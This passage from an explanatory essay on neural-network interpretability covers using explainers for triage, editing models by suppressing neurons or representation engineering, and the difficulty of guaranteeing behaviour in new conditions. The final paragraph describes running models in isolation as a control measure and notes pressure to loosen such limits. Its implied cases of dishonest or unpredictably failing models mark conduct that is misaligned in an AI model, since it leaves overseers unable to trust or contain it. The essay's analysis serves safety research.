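Triage, or deciding what to look at first, tolerates even more error, because researchers can check each lead before relying on it. Li and colleagues' explainers are accurate enough for this, and so were the partly invented descriptions that led Anthropic to the faulty training examples. Biologists use AlphaFold in a similar way to choose which proteins to study in the laboratory.

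### Editing and assurance

Changing a model requires knowing something about what causes its behavior. A predictor that uses only prompts and replies can't show a developer which activations to alter. A predictor that is accurate on existing cases may also be wrong about altered ones, as AlphaFold often is about mutations that unfold a protein.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents some property. The pattern must contain information about the property, removing that information must harm the model's performance on tasks that need it, and inserting the pattern from another input must make the model mistake one case for the other. A probe can check the first, but the other two need interventions. The tests also make a sensible checklist for editing.

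Rough edits don't require full reverse-engineering. Suppressing date neurons was enough to correct Llama's comparison of 9.11 with 9.9, and Hendrycks and Hiscott report using representation engineering to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Precise edits are harder. Changing the planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 worked only about half the time. The Chinchilla study also suggests that an edit to components that handle one question format might leave the behaviour intact in another.

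Assuring a network's behavior in new conditions requires the most understanding, because the developer has no record of similar cases and may not be able to check the answer before harm occurs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that guarantees about critical systems may require highly precise explanations. Trials without failures can't guarantee that rare failures won't happen, and forecasts from tested prompts may not hold for new ones. Nobody can yet derive a guarantee from a network's structure either, since even a network with 432 weights is still too hard to analyze this way.

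For now, developers can limit what a model is able to do, as *The limited upside of interpretability* recommends. The paper compares running models in isolation to studying dangerous viruses in a high-security laboratory. Such limits reduce the damage from failures that nobody predicted, but they also make the model less useful, so developers will be under pressure to loosen them before they have a better way to estimate the risk.
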